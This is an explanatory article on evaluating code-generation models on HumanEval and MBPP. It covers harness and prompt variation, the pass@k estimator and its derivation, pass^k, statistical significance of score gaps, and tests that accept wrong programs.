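The UK government's version of HumanEval, in Inspect Evals' *HumanEval*, is based on OpenAI's implementation and adds sandboxing. Researchers also modify the official harness. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) extracted code from Markdown blocks and removed any repeated prompt text before running OpenAI's harness with a limit of 10 seconds instead of three. Two papers that both report using the official harness can therefore grade the same reply differently.

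### Why one model gets several scores

Some of the variation comes from how the model generates its answers. With greedy decoding (a temperature of zero), the model gives one answer per problem. With random sampling, evaluators average over many answers. Liu and colleagues did both on HumanEval, and here are three of their results for the first-attempt score, pass@1:

| Model | Greedy decoding | Random sampling |
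|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 69.4% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 71.6% |

WizardCoder-CodeLlama tied for first among these three with greedy decoding, but came last by almost eight points with random sampling. For most of the models that Liu and colleagues tested both ways, though, the greedy and sampling scores were within about two points of each other.

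The prompt's wording can matter far more, especially if it omits the function name that MBPP's tests use. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, a Qwen base model solved 12.45% of MBPP problems under the original prompts, counting a problem as solved if any of 128 samples passed. When the researchers added the expected function name to each prompt and generated new samples, the model solved 79.38%. Most of the earlier failures are therefore weak evidence about whether the model could write the code.

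Base models often also get worked examples (other problems with their solutions) in the prompt. Austin and colleagues tested their largest model on MBPP with different sets of examples, changing nothing else. The model solved about 60% of the problems with the best set, but far fewer with many others. Failed answers often referred to things from the examples, such as a data structure created in one of them. Some of the worst sets made the model write long, repetitive answers that ran out of space. Short examples that used external libraries worked best.

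No set of examples was best for every problem. With one set, the model solved 19 problems that it missed with the best set. Counting a problem as solved if the model solved it with any set raised the total from 59.6% to 66.4%, though some of that gain would have come from the extra attempts alone. The headline result of 59.6% appears to come from the best set, so a typical prompt would have given a lower score.

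Worked examples are now rare in prompts for chat models. By early 2025 everyone was testing these models without them, according to RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*. OpenAI's *simple evals*, a set of harnesses it used for its own published scores, gives plain instructions. OpenAI describes worked examples and role-playing prompts as leftovers from testing base models and models that were worse at following instructions. Austin and colleagues used both in their prompt, which began by telling the model that it was an expert Python programmer. Scores from 2021 and 2025 may therefore come from quite different prompts.

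Different scorers can give the same samples different scores. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* graded one set of samples with its own harness and with the scorer from an earlier study. The older scorer couldn't process the tests for eleven HumanEval problems and gave every answer to them zero. The paper's harness had stricter checks against false passes, but its overall pass@k scores were still 0.6 to 2.6 points higher.

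Changes to the benchmark software can have a similar effect. When EvalPlus updated MBPP+, it removed 21 of the 399 problems because their original tests were wrong, and improved how it checks answers. EvalPlus told users to expect scores about four points higher for the same model.

*dQwen3.5* (2026) retested several other groups' models with its own harness and compared 18 results, on coding and other benchmarks, with the published scores. The median difference was about two points. But Dream-7B, which had a published HumanEval score of 57.9%, got 44.5% in the retest, a difference of 22 problems out of 164. A related model, Dream-Coder-7B, lost less than one point on HumanEval but differed by about 13 points on MBPP. The paper attributes the two large gaps to different choices in generating or processing the output.

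The main comparison still used the same generation settings for every model. This prevents developers from choosing settings that favor their own models, but it can put a model at a disadvantage if it works best with different ones. On HumanEval, Dream-7B scored 22.5 points higher than LLaDA-8B's published score, but its lead over LLaDA-8B was 11 points with the shared settings.

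## What does pass@k measure, and how is it calculated?

pass@k is the probability that a model solves a problem when it gets k attempts and only one of them has to work. Suppose that a fraction p of the programs a model writes for some problem pass all the tests. A single sample then fails with probability 1 − p. If the samples are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the others, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one passes is therefore

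pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this value over its problems. Codex's success rates on the three example problems in the HumanEval paper show how the calculation works:

| Problem | pass@1 (= p) | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to every number in a list (`incr_list`) | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Add up the odd numbers in even positions | 0.170 | 0.845 | 1.000 |
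| Write the decoder for a given encoder | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 |
| Average | 0.358 | 0.631 | 0.798 |

Extra attempts make little difference for `incr_list`, which Codex usually gets right on the first try, but they turn the second problem from a likely failure into a near-certain success. Codex would probably fail to write the decoder even with 100 attempts.

The formula has to be applied to each problem before the results are averaged. If you averaged the three success rates first and used that average, 0.358, in the formula, you would get a pass@10 of 0.988 instead of 0.631. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that averaging first generally gives a different quantity. The result is never lower than the correct one, and the error is large when a model is much better at some problems than at others.

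The 12-billion-parameter Codex scored 28.8% on the 164 HumanEval problems at k = 1, 46.8% at k = 10 and 72.3% at k = 100, according to the results table in Chen and colleagues' paper. (The abstract gives 70.2% for 100 samples.) If Codex had had a 28.8% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, it would have solved about 97% of them within ten attempts. The actual score was less than half that because Codex solved some problems on most attempts and others almost never.

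Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different scores at higher k. For example, two models could both have a pass@1 of 0.5. If the first has a 50% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, its pass@10 is 0.999. If the second always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half, its pass@10 is 0.5.

### Estimating pass@k from samples

Evaluators can't observe p directly, so they estimate pass@k from a limited number of samples. Kulal and colleagues generated k programs per problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed. This estimate is correct on average but noisy, because each problem scores 0 or 1 based on a single batch of k programs.

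Chen and colleagues reduced the noise by generating n samples per problem, with n larger than k (200, for values of k up to 100). They counted the number c that passed, then calculated how often a random batch of k samples from those n would contain at least one that passed.

Suppose a model writes 10 programs, 3 of them pass, and you want pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose 5 of the 10 programs. Seven programs failed, and there are 21 ways to choose 5 of those 7, so 21 of the 252 choices contain no passing program. The estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917.

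In general, with C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a, the estimator is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

When k is 1, the estimator equals c/n, the share of samples that passed. When n equals k, there is only one possible batch, so the estimator gives 0 or 1, as the older method does. *Towards LLM-based Root Cause Analysis of Hardware Design Failures* (2025) used it this way, with five answers per problem. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) points out that the estimator is undefined with fewer than k samples. If no sample passed, the estimate is zero for every k, but the model might still have a small chance of solving the problem.

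Drawing more samples per problem makes the pass@k estimate less variable. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends drawing at least two to four times k samples. For cases where that is too expensive, *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, by Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, proposes pooling information across problems.

### Why the estimator is right on average

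An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. This one is unbiased because any batch of k samples, chosen without looking at the results, consists of k independent attempts, and the probability that they all fail is (1 − p)^k. This holds for every batch, so the expected share of batches without a passing program is also (1 − p)^k. The batches overlap, which affects how much the estimate varies but not its average.

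Chen and colleagues prove the same thing with algebra. The probability that exactly i of the n samples pass is C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i). They multiply this by the share of batches that would then contain only failures, and add up the results for every i from 0 to n − k:

```
Σ [C(n−i, k) / C(n, k)] · C(n, i) · p^i · (1−p)^(n−i)
   = (1−p)^k · Σ C(n−k, i) · p^i · (1−p)^(n−k−i)
   = (1−p)^k
```

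The first step works because the three counts simplify to C(n − k, i). The remaining sum adds the probabilities of every possible number of passes among n − k samples, so it equals 1.

### Why not put c/n into the first formula?

Estimating p as c/n and calculating 1 − (1 − c/n)^k seems simpler. With 3 passing programs out of 10 and k = 5, this plug-in formula gives 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.832, while the estimator gives 0.917.

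A smaller example shows that the plug-in formula underestimates pass@k on average. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem, and you draw two samples to estimate pass@2. The true value is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75.

| Samples that pass | Probability | Unbiased estimator | Plug-in formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 0.625 |

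When k is more than 1, substituting the observed share c/n for p in the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k underestimates pass@k on average. This is because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. The errors in c/n cancel on average, but an error on the low side raises the estimated chance of failure by more than an equal error on the high side reduces it.

The two calculations also assume different ways of drawing a batch. In the example with 10 programs, 0.7^5 is the chance of drawing five failures if you put each program back before drawing the next. The same failed program can then be drawn several times, even though a repeat is not a new attempt. The unbiased estimator assumes you draw without putting programs back.

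Chen and colleagues found that the gap doesn't fully close even when n is more than five times k. The gap shrinks as n grows, so a model can seem to improve just because its evaluators drew more samples. The unbiased estimator may vary slightly more when n is small, but it allows a fair comparison between evaluations with different numbers of samples.

### Avoiding huge numbers

With 200 samples and k = 100, there are about 9 × 10^58 possible batches. Dividing numbers of that size can cause numerical errors, so Chen and colleagues published a short script that multiplies small factors instead.

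The example with 10 programs shows where the factors come from. A batch contains 5 of the 10 programs, so it leaves out the first passing program with probability 1 − 5/10. If it does, its 5 programs are among the other 9, and it leaves out the second passing program with probability 1 − 5/9. For the third, the probability is 1 − 5/8. The chance that the batch misses all three is

(1 − 5/8)(1 − 5/9)(1 − 5/10) = 0.083

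This equals 21/252, and subtracting it from 1 gives 0.917 again. In general, the product has one factor of 1 − k/i for each whole number i from n − c + 1 to n.

If fewer than k samples failed, every batch of k contains a passing one. For example, if 7 out of 10 samples pass, the 3 failures can't fill a batch of 5. The script checks for this case first and returns 1.

### Why the best temperature depends on k

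The best temperature for pass@1 is usually lower than the best one for pass@100. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100. Austin and colleagues saw the same pattern on MBPP. Their largest model did best at low temperatures when it had one attempt, but it began to solve more problems at higher temperatures when it had 10.

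Chen and colleagues explain this by the fact that a higher temperature makes the samples more varied, and pass@k requires only one of them to be correct. At temperature zero, a model gives the same answer every time, so extra attempts are useless.

Jeong (2026) argues in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* that this explanation is incomplete. For a single problem, 1 − (1 − p)^k always rises when p rises, so the temperature that gives the highest p is best for every k. The best temperature for a whole benchmark can change with k only because problems respond differently to temperature.

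Jeong gives an invented example in which half of the problems are easy and half are hard. Raising the temperature makes the model less reliable on the easy problems but helps it with the hard ones:

| Temperature | p on easy problems | p on hard problems | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.425 | 0.972 |
| 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.990 |

At k = 1, the higher temperature lowers the score on easy problems more than it raises the score on hard ones. With ten attempts, the model will almost certainly solve an easy problem at either temperature, so most of the remaining failures are on hard problems, where the higher temperature helps.

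The pattern can also reverse. In another of Jeong's examples, four fifths of the problems benefit from a higher temperature. The best temperature is 1 for a single attempt but falls toward 0.42 as k grows, because the remaining fifth become the hard ones at high temperatures. Jeong's work is purely theoretical, so it doesn't establish how often this happens with real models.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured the success rate on each problem separately, typically drawing 1,500 samples at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. They used four models and three benchmarks, one of them for coding. On nearly all problems, the model either was right at temperature zero and got worse as the temperature rose, or was wrong at zero, improved up to some temperature and then declined. In the second case, the best temperature varied from problem to problem.

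Orly and colleagues therefore also tried spreading the attempts over several temperatures. The best mixture beat any fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k. Most evaluators probably don't need a mixture, though, because choosing one temperature to suit k recovered much of the gain.

Many evaluators sample programs at a low temperature for pass@1 and a higher one for larger values of k. Cassano and colleagues, for instance, used a temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@10 and pass@100, with 200 samples at each temperature. The pass@1 and pass@100 scores in one row of a results table may therefore be calculated from different sets of programs.

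### Someone has to find the right program

A high pass@100 is useful only if someone can tell which of the 100 programs works. Chen and colleagues describe the score as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best sample. They also measured what happens without the oracle, using Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on correct, self-contained functions:

| How the program was chosen | Problems solved |
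|---|---|
| Single sample, no choice | 37.7% |
| From 100 samples, by the model's own probabilities | 44.5% |
| From 100 samples, by the hidden tests | 77.5% |

The second method averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token as it wrote a program, and picks the program with the highest average. This worked better than picking at random, but the improvement was only about a sixth of that from using the hidden tests. Using the sum of the logarithms instead was sometimes slightly worse than picking at random, perhaps because a sum favors short programs.

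Chen and colleagues also tried using a model that writes docstrings from code, picking the program from which it was most likely to produce the original docstring. This worked better than picking at random but worse than picking by average log probability.

Filtering programs with a few tests can help much more. Problems in APPS come with three example inputs and outputs, so Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 Codex programs per problem and kept those that passed the examples. On introductory problems, this raised the success rate of a single program from 4.1% to 22.8%. At least one of the 1,000 programs passed the full tests on 25.0% of these problems. A user with a few good examples can therefore get most of the benefit of a large k, at least on problems like these.

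Pass@k uses the same tests to select a program and to grade it, so a wrong program that passes them counts as a success. Drawing more samples gives the model more chances to produce such a program.

### What large values of k can show

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, objects in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (2026) that pass@k is "exponentially forgiving". If success means rolling a 20 on a twenty-sided die, each roll has a 5% chance of success, but pass@100, the chance of at least one 20 in 100 rolls, is 99.4%. Brooker accepts the measure for simple tasks with a reliable automatic check and no person waiting for the answer, but thinks it should be used rarely and with careful justification.

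Some researchers use a large k to find out which problems a model can solve at all. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The base models already produced correct answers within 128 or 1,024 attempts, and the paper suggests that the training did not extend what they could solve. It also acknowledges that even random text would contain a solution if k were astronomically large.

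Later results are mixed. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that a small base model caught up with its trained version on competition mathematics as k grew, but a larger one didn't. Training helped both sizes solve more logic puzzles. The paper advises caution because pass@k is sensitive to settings such as temperature. In *QuestA*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that training on easy mathematics problems lowered pass@k at large k, while training on hard ones raised it but took much longer.

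Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 business tasks. Training raised pass@1 by 4 to 15 percentage points in all five areas tested. By k = 5 the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and at k = 20 the two models scored almost the same. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve occasionally. Pass@20 alone would not show this improvement, which matters to a user who asks only once.

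### Scores that shouldn't be compared

The 59.6% that Austin and colleagues reported for MBPP is a pass@80 in today's terms, and the corresponding pass@1 is about 17%. Many of the solved problems had only one or two correct programs among the 80 samples.

Austin and colleagues chose the higher figure because a user who has the tests can automatically discard programs that fail them. They also reported the share of samples that were correct, which they described as a measure of reliability. The 59.6% is not directly comparable with Codex's 28.8% on HumanEval, because it allows 80 attempts per problem instead of one and comes from a different set of problems.

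According to *Dr. Boot* (2025), such differences make published results hard to compare. Most papers since 2021 use the estimator from Chen and colleagues, but at least one seems to have kept the older method. Some use greedy decoding and others sample at various temperatures. A pass@k score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of samples, the temperature and the calculation method.

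A more serious mistake is to treat unit tests as attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an implementation that set n to the number of tests for a single program and c to the number it passed. Suppose one program passes 4 of its 10 tests and another passes 2 of its 5. Both programs are wrong and pass 40% of their tests, but at k = 5 the misused formula gives the first 0.976 and the second 1.000.

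These numbers don't measure anything useful. The estimator needs n separate programs, each of which either solves the problem or doesn't. Tests of a single program are not independent attempts, since one missing bracket would make all of them fail. And a program that passes only one test out of five hasn't solved the problem.

In a simulation on artificial data by Jiang and colleagues, the misused formula gave scores of 0.96 to 0.98 where the correct calculation gave 0.00 to 0.12. They describe this misuse as common, but the only faulty implementation they identify is in their own benchmark, CodeBench, so they don't show how widespread the error is.

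The name of the corrected score, reliability@k, is also misleading, because the score is ordinary pass@k with whole attempts counted properly. At k = 5, it still requires only one success in five attempts.

### When every attempt has to work

*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for AI agents that deal with customers, introduced a stricter measure called pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"). It is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. For a task with success rate p, it equals pᵏ. An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

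The estimator for pass^k is the fraction of possible k-attempt batches in which every attempt passed, C(c, k) / C(n, k). If 3 of 10 attempts passed, 3 of the 45 possible pairs contain only passing attempts, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.067. Using c/n as the pass rate instead gives 0.3² = 0.09. This plug-in estimate is too high on average for pass^k, whereas for pass@k it is too low.

At k = 1, pass@k and pass^k are equal. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, and the gap between them shows how often a model's success depends on luck. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested agents on multi-stage analytical tasks. On one group of 48 tasks with three attempts each, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once on 26 tasks (a pass@3 of 0.542) and every time on 15 (a pass^3 of 0.312).

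pass^k can also reverse the order of two models. The model with a 50% chance on every problem had a pass@10 of 0.999, but its pass^10 is only 0.001. The model that always solves half of the problems scores 0.5 on both measures.

The right measure depends on how people will use the model. A programmer who asks for a function once and wants to use the result needs a high pass@1. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes pass@1 as often the most interesting measure for coding. pass@k suits software that can generate many programs cheaply and test them reliably. pass^k suits an agent that must handle the same kind of request correctly every time, such as one that processes refunds.

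For HumanEval and MBPP, pass@1 is usually the most useful of the three, since strong models now solve nearly all of HumanEval on the first attempt and raising k can barely increase their scores. But estimating pass@1 reliably still requires repeated sampling, because a single run can score high or low by chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that many papers on agents report only pass@1, too often from a single run, and rarely mention how many runs they used.

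## When is a difference between two scores real?

HumanEval has 164 problems, so each is worth 0.61 percentage points, and a seemingly large gap between two scores may come from a handful of problems. If one model solves 148 problems and another solves 153, each with one sample per problem, they score 90.2% and 93.3%. The second model may be better, but two equally good models would often differ by this much.

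### Two kinds of chance

A model may happen to solve a problem that it usually gets wrong. A benchmark may happen to contain problems that suit one model better than another. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these prediction noise and data noise. Drawing more samples per problem reduces only prediction noise.

Two models from the previous section, both with a pass@1 of 0.5, show the difference. The first has a 50% chance of solving each problem, so its score varies from run to run, and averaging many runs brings it close to 50%. The second always solves the same half of the problems, so it scores exactly 50% on every run, but on a fresh set of 164 similar problems it could easily solve 75 or 90 rather than 82.

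Most models fall somewhere in between. If p is a model's success rate on a problem, N is the number of problems and K is the number of samples per problem, the variance of the average score is

(variance of p across problems + average of p(1 − p) / K) / N

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case in which the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance across problems is then 1/12, and the average of p(1 − p) is 1/6. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, which measures how far a score typically lands from its long-run value. For a benchmark the size of HumanEval, Miller's case gives these figures:

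| Samples per problem | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 2.8 |
| Unlimited | 2.3 |

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the prediction noise, even though it takes less compute. On true/false questions with the same even spread of success rates, a model that always gives its likelier answer will get each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the prediction noise but raises the variance across questions from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it. Wang saw something similar on CRUXEval, a benchmark about predicting the inputs and outputs of Python functions. Lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 made data noise larger than prediction noise and left the total about the same.

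These calculations assume the problems were drawn at random from a large pool, but OpenAI's staff didn't draw HumanEval's problems that way. At best, then, a standard error estimates how much a score might change if the same people wrote another 164 problems in the same way. It can't show whether HumanEval is representative of programming.

### Error bars for one score

With one sample per problem, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/N), where s is the score and N is the number of problems. At a score of 90%, that is 2.3 points for HumanEval's 164 problems and 1.3 points for MBPP's 500 test problems. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so the interval for a HumanEval score of 90% runs from about 85% to 95%.

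The formula becomes unreliable near 100%, where strong models now score. For a model that solves 161 problems, the interval runs from 96.1% to 100.2%. For a model that solves all 164, the standard error is zero, even though a model with a long-run success rate of 98.2% would get a perfect score about one time in 20.

Error bars are also too small when evaluators count related answers as independent. OpenAI's example run has 32,800 programs but only 164 problems. Treating each program as a separate problem would give a standard error of 0.17 points for a score of 90%. Evaluators can avoid this by averaging the results for each problem first, then calculating the standard error from the 164 averages.

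Results on translated versions of a problem are also not independent, since a problem that is hard in Python is probably hard in Java too. Miller measured the effect on MGSM, which contains 250 mathematics questions, each in several languages. Grouping the versions of each question raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. HumanEval in 18 languages therefore provides much less independent evidence than 18 separate benchmarks.

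### Comparing models on the same problems

For the models that solved 148 and 153 problems, the standard errors are 2.3 and 2.0 points. If the models had taken different tests, the standard error of the gap would be √(2.3² + 2.0²), or 3.0 points. The gap itself is 3.0 points, which gives a p-value of about 0.31. (The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05.)

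When two models are tested on the same problems, many of those problems are probably easy for both. A paired comparison accounts for this by counting only the problems that one model solved and the other failed, because the rest don't show which model is better. If the models were equally good, each of the counted problems would be equally likely to favor either one.

Suppose the better model won all five disagreements. The chance of five heads in a row is 1/32, and five tails would be just as extreme, so the p-value is 2/32, or 0.06. If it won ten and lost five, the gap would be the same but the evidence much weaker:

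| Problems only the better model solved | Problems only the other model solved | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 11 | 0.44 |

The last row is the most the two models could disagree, because between them they failed 27 times.

The standard error of the gap falls from 3.0 points to 1.3 in the first case and 2.3 in the second. The p-value in the second case is still only slightly below 0.31, because an exact coin-toss calculation gives larger p-values than the usual approximation when there are few disagreements.

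With one sample per problem, a gap of five problems can't be significant at the 0.05 level, no matter which problems the two models disagree on. A gap of six can be, if one model solves six problems that the other fails and fails none that the other solves (p = 0.03). So a model that solves all 164 HumanEval problems isn't significantly better than one that solves 159, or 97%.

A reader who has only the two scores can't run this test, because it requires each model's results on every problem. Wang offers a rule of thumb instead. Across many pairs of models, the standard error of the paired gap was close to the standard error of a single score, √(s(1 − s)/N). At 90% on HumanEval, a gap must therefore be about 4.6 points to be likely to be significant. A benchmark would need about 3,500 problems for a one-point gap to be significant at the same score.

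Wang explains the rule by assuming that two models of similar ability have the same success rate u on each problem, and that u is close to 0 or 1 for most problems. The variance of the difference on one problem is then 2u(1 − u), which averages to exactly s(1 − s) if u follows a Beta distribution with parameters s and 1 − s, as Wang assumes. For our two models, the rule predicts about 12 disagreements, so a split like ten to five is much more realistic than five to zero.

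Pairing helps most when the evaluators also average over many samples. For two models that each solve about half of HumanEval, where the noise is greatest, Wang gives these approximate thresholds:

| Comparison | Smallest significant gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one sample per problem | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many samples | 8 |
| Paired, one sample per problem | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many samples | 2–4 |

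The last row is much lower because the same problems tend to be hard for different models. Pairing scores by problem therefore cancels most of the data noise, and averaging over many samples per problem removes the prediction noise that remains. A three-point gap that is undetectable with one sample per problem may well be detectable this way, though it might still be unimportant. With enough samples, even the difference between a model that is right 61% of the time on every question and one that is right 60% of the time is statistically significant.

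Published error bars are often unpaired. According to Wang, Meta's Llama 3 report gives 95% intervals of about ±7 points, and many of the differences in it are smaller than the roughly 10 points needed for statistical significance with such intervals.

### Noise measured on real models

*Eval-Arena*, an earlier project that Wang worked on, compared thousands of pairs of models on existing benchmarks, including HumanEval+ and MBPP+. It applied the coin-toss test to each pair and recorded the smallest gap that was significant and the largest that wasn't:

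| Benchmark | Problems | Smallest significant gap | Largest non-significant gap | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 4.9 points | 9.8 points | 1.12 |
| HumanEval+ | 164 | 6.7 points | 9.8 points | 0.50 |
| MBPP | 378 | 3.7 points | 5.8 points | 1.98 |
| MBPP+ | 378 | 4.2 points | 5.6 points | 1.66 |

On HumanEval, no gap of fewer than eight problems between two models was significant, and one gap of 16 wasn't either. These thresholds come from models available around 2024. They should be somewhat lower for models near a perfect score, because there are fewer problems on which their results can differ.

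The project's notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Eval Arena*, explain why the thresholds are so high. Whenever two models had roughly similar scores, they disagreed on at least 20 or so problems, and the weaker model always solved some of those. No such pair had a result like five to zero, where one model solves every problem they disagree on.

The last column gives a signal-to-noise ratio: the score gap between a larger and a smaller model from the same family, divided by the gap's standard deviation and scaled to a doubling in size. On HumanEval+, doubling a model's size typically moved its score by only half a standard deviation, and some larger models scored below smaller ones from the same family, including in the Claude 3 series. On MBPP+, the models in every family ranked in the expected order.

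The extra tests in HumanEval+ make each verdict more accurate but don't add any problems. MBPP+ has more than twice as many problems, and Ecosyste.ms records that the larger number seemed to outweigh their lower quality.

Combining benchmarks is another way to get more problems. Wang suggests dividing the gap on each benchmark by its standard error, adding the results, and dividing the sum by the square root of the number of benchmarks. If a model leads by 1.3 standard errors on HumanEval and 1.6 on MBPP, neither lead is significant alone, but the combined value is 2.05, which is just enough to be significant. Averaging the raw scores works less well because noise from a small benchmark can obscure the result from a large one.

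### How noisy is pass@k?

*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* calculated the largest 95% margins that sampling noise could produce in a pass@k score based on n samples per problem:

| Benchmark | n = 128, k = 32 | n = 32, k = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (164 problems) | ±3.4 points | ±5.0 points |
| MBPP (974 problems) | ±1.4 points | ±2.0 points |

The MBPP margins are too narrow for most evaluations, which use only the 500 test problems or a smaller selection. For a mathematics benchmark with 500 problems, the paper gives margins of ±1.9 and ±2.9 points.

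The margin is widest when a model has about a 1 in n chance of solving each problem. It will then produce zero, one or two correct programs by luck, and with n = 2k the estimate for that problem will be 0, 0.5 or about 0.76. If n equaled k, the estimate would be either 0 or 1, and the worst-case margin on HumanEval would be ±7.7 points.

Actual margins are smaller than the worst case because a model's success rate on many problems is close to 0 or 1. Still, it is optimistic to call the estimates stable enough when n is two to four times k, as the paper does in recommending that range. The paper's own method scored 96.2% on HumanEval at k = 32, against 95.0% for the best alternative, a gap well inside the worst-case margin. The margins also exclude data noise.

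### A Bayesian alternative

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose to replace both pass@k and plain average accuracy with a Bayesian estimate of a model's success rate. They start by assuming that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely for each problem, and then update on the results. If c of n samples pass, the estimate is

(c + 1) / (n + 2)

Under a uniform starting assumption, the estimated pass rate for 3 passes out of 10 is 0.333 instead of 0.3. For no passes out of 10, it is 0.083 instead of zero, which allows for the possibility that the model was unlucky. The overall score is the average of these estimates over the problems, and a simple formula gives its uncertainty. The same method can handle more than two outcomes, such as wrong, partly right and right, with a Dirichlet distribution, which covers the probabilities of several categories at once.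 Evaluators can also replace the uniform starting assumption with results from a related model.

The uniform assumption fits HumanEval poorly because strong models solve nearly every problem. If a model solves 153 of 164 problems with one sample each, the formula estimates its success rate at 64%, although its average accuracy is 93%. This gap shrinks with more samples per problem. Hariri and colleagues prove that under this assumption their estimate always ranks models in the same order as average accuracy.

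One study ran 11 models on four mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and BrUMO 2025), with 80 attempts per question. It took the ranking from all 80 attempts as the reference, then repeatedly resampled the attempts to see how many were needed before the ranking matched the reference and stayed that way. On HMMT, the Bayesian ranking took about 44 attempts on average, and the ranking from the best version of pass@k took about 70. On BrUMO, the figures were 27 and 49. On AIME 2025, the Bayesian ranking didn't reliably settle even within 80 attempts.

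In one simulation, the models were sets of biased coins, so their true success rates were known. For two models with success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions, it took about 199 attempts per question to be 95% confident which was better.

These results are a good argument for averaging, but not specifically for Bayesian statistics, because average accuracy gives the same rankings just as quickly. The comparison is also biased toward averaging because its reference ranking is based on average accuracy, so it rates pass@k lower wherever pass@k measures something different. None of the experiments used a coding benchmark.

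The Bayesian method's contribution is its uncertainty estimate, which covers only prediction noise. As the number of attempts grows, the interval's width shrinks toward zero, even on a competition with 30 questions. The interval can therefore show that one model is better on those questions, but not that it would be better on new ones. Hariri and colleagues also advise against declaring a winner when two intervals overlap. That rule is safe but strict. When the two scores have equal standard errors, it requires a gap of 3.9 standard errors, while a direct test of the difference requires 2.8.

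Pass@k measures something different from average accuracy, which is a good defence against the criticism that its rankings are unstable. Wang imagines one model that has a 10% chance of solving any problem, and another that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The second has the higher average success rate, 50% to 10%. But with ten attempts per problem and a reliable way to recognize a correct answer, the first scores 65% and the second still scores 50%. With enough attempts, the first solves nearly everything. Average accuracy therefore gives a stable ranking that favors the wrong model if you intend to generate many programs and keep one that works.

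## How often do the tests accept wrong programs?

The tests accept some wrong programs, which the error bars in the previous section don't account for. Most estimates for HumanEval and MBPP are that 5% to 30% of accepted programs are false positives, depending on the model and how many attempts it gets.

### MBPP's own check

One of the first estimates came from Austin and colleagues, who looked for wrong programs among those that MBPP's tests had accepted. Problem 11 asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. Their best model wrote functions that delete every occurrence, and all of them passed:

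| Test | Correct answer | Answer if every occurrence goes |
|---|---|---|
| `remove_Occ("hello", "l")` | `"heo"` | `"heo"` |
| `remove_Occ("abcda", "a")` | `"bcd"` | `"bcd"` |
| `remove_Occ("PHP", "P")` | `"H"` | `"H"` |
| Added later: `remove_Occ("hellolloll", "l")` | `"helollol"` | `"heoo"` |

In the three original tests, the character occurs exactly twice, so removing the first and last occurrence is the same as removing all of them.

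To see how common such cases were, Austin and colleagues wrote harder tests for 50 of the 500 test problems. The model passed the original tests on 33 of the 50 (66%) but passed on only 29 (58%) with the harder tests added, so 4 of the 33 apparent solutions (12%) were wrong. With so few problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 28%.

The check also misses some false positives, because a problem counted as solved if any of 80 samples passed. If one accepted sample was right and ten were wrong, the problem still counted as solved even when the harder tests rejected all ten.

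The hard-coded program for Woodall numbers is also a false positive, but of a rare kind. More commonly, as in problem 11, a program solves a slightly different problem and its outputs match the expected ones on every test.

### How EvalPlus generates tests

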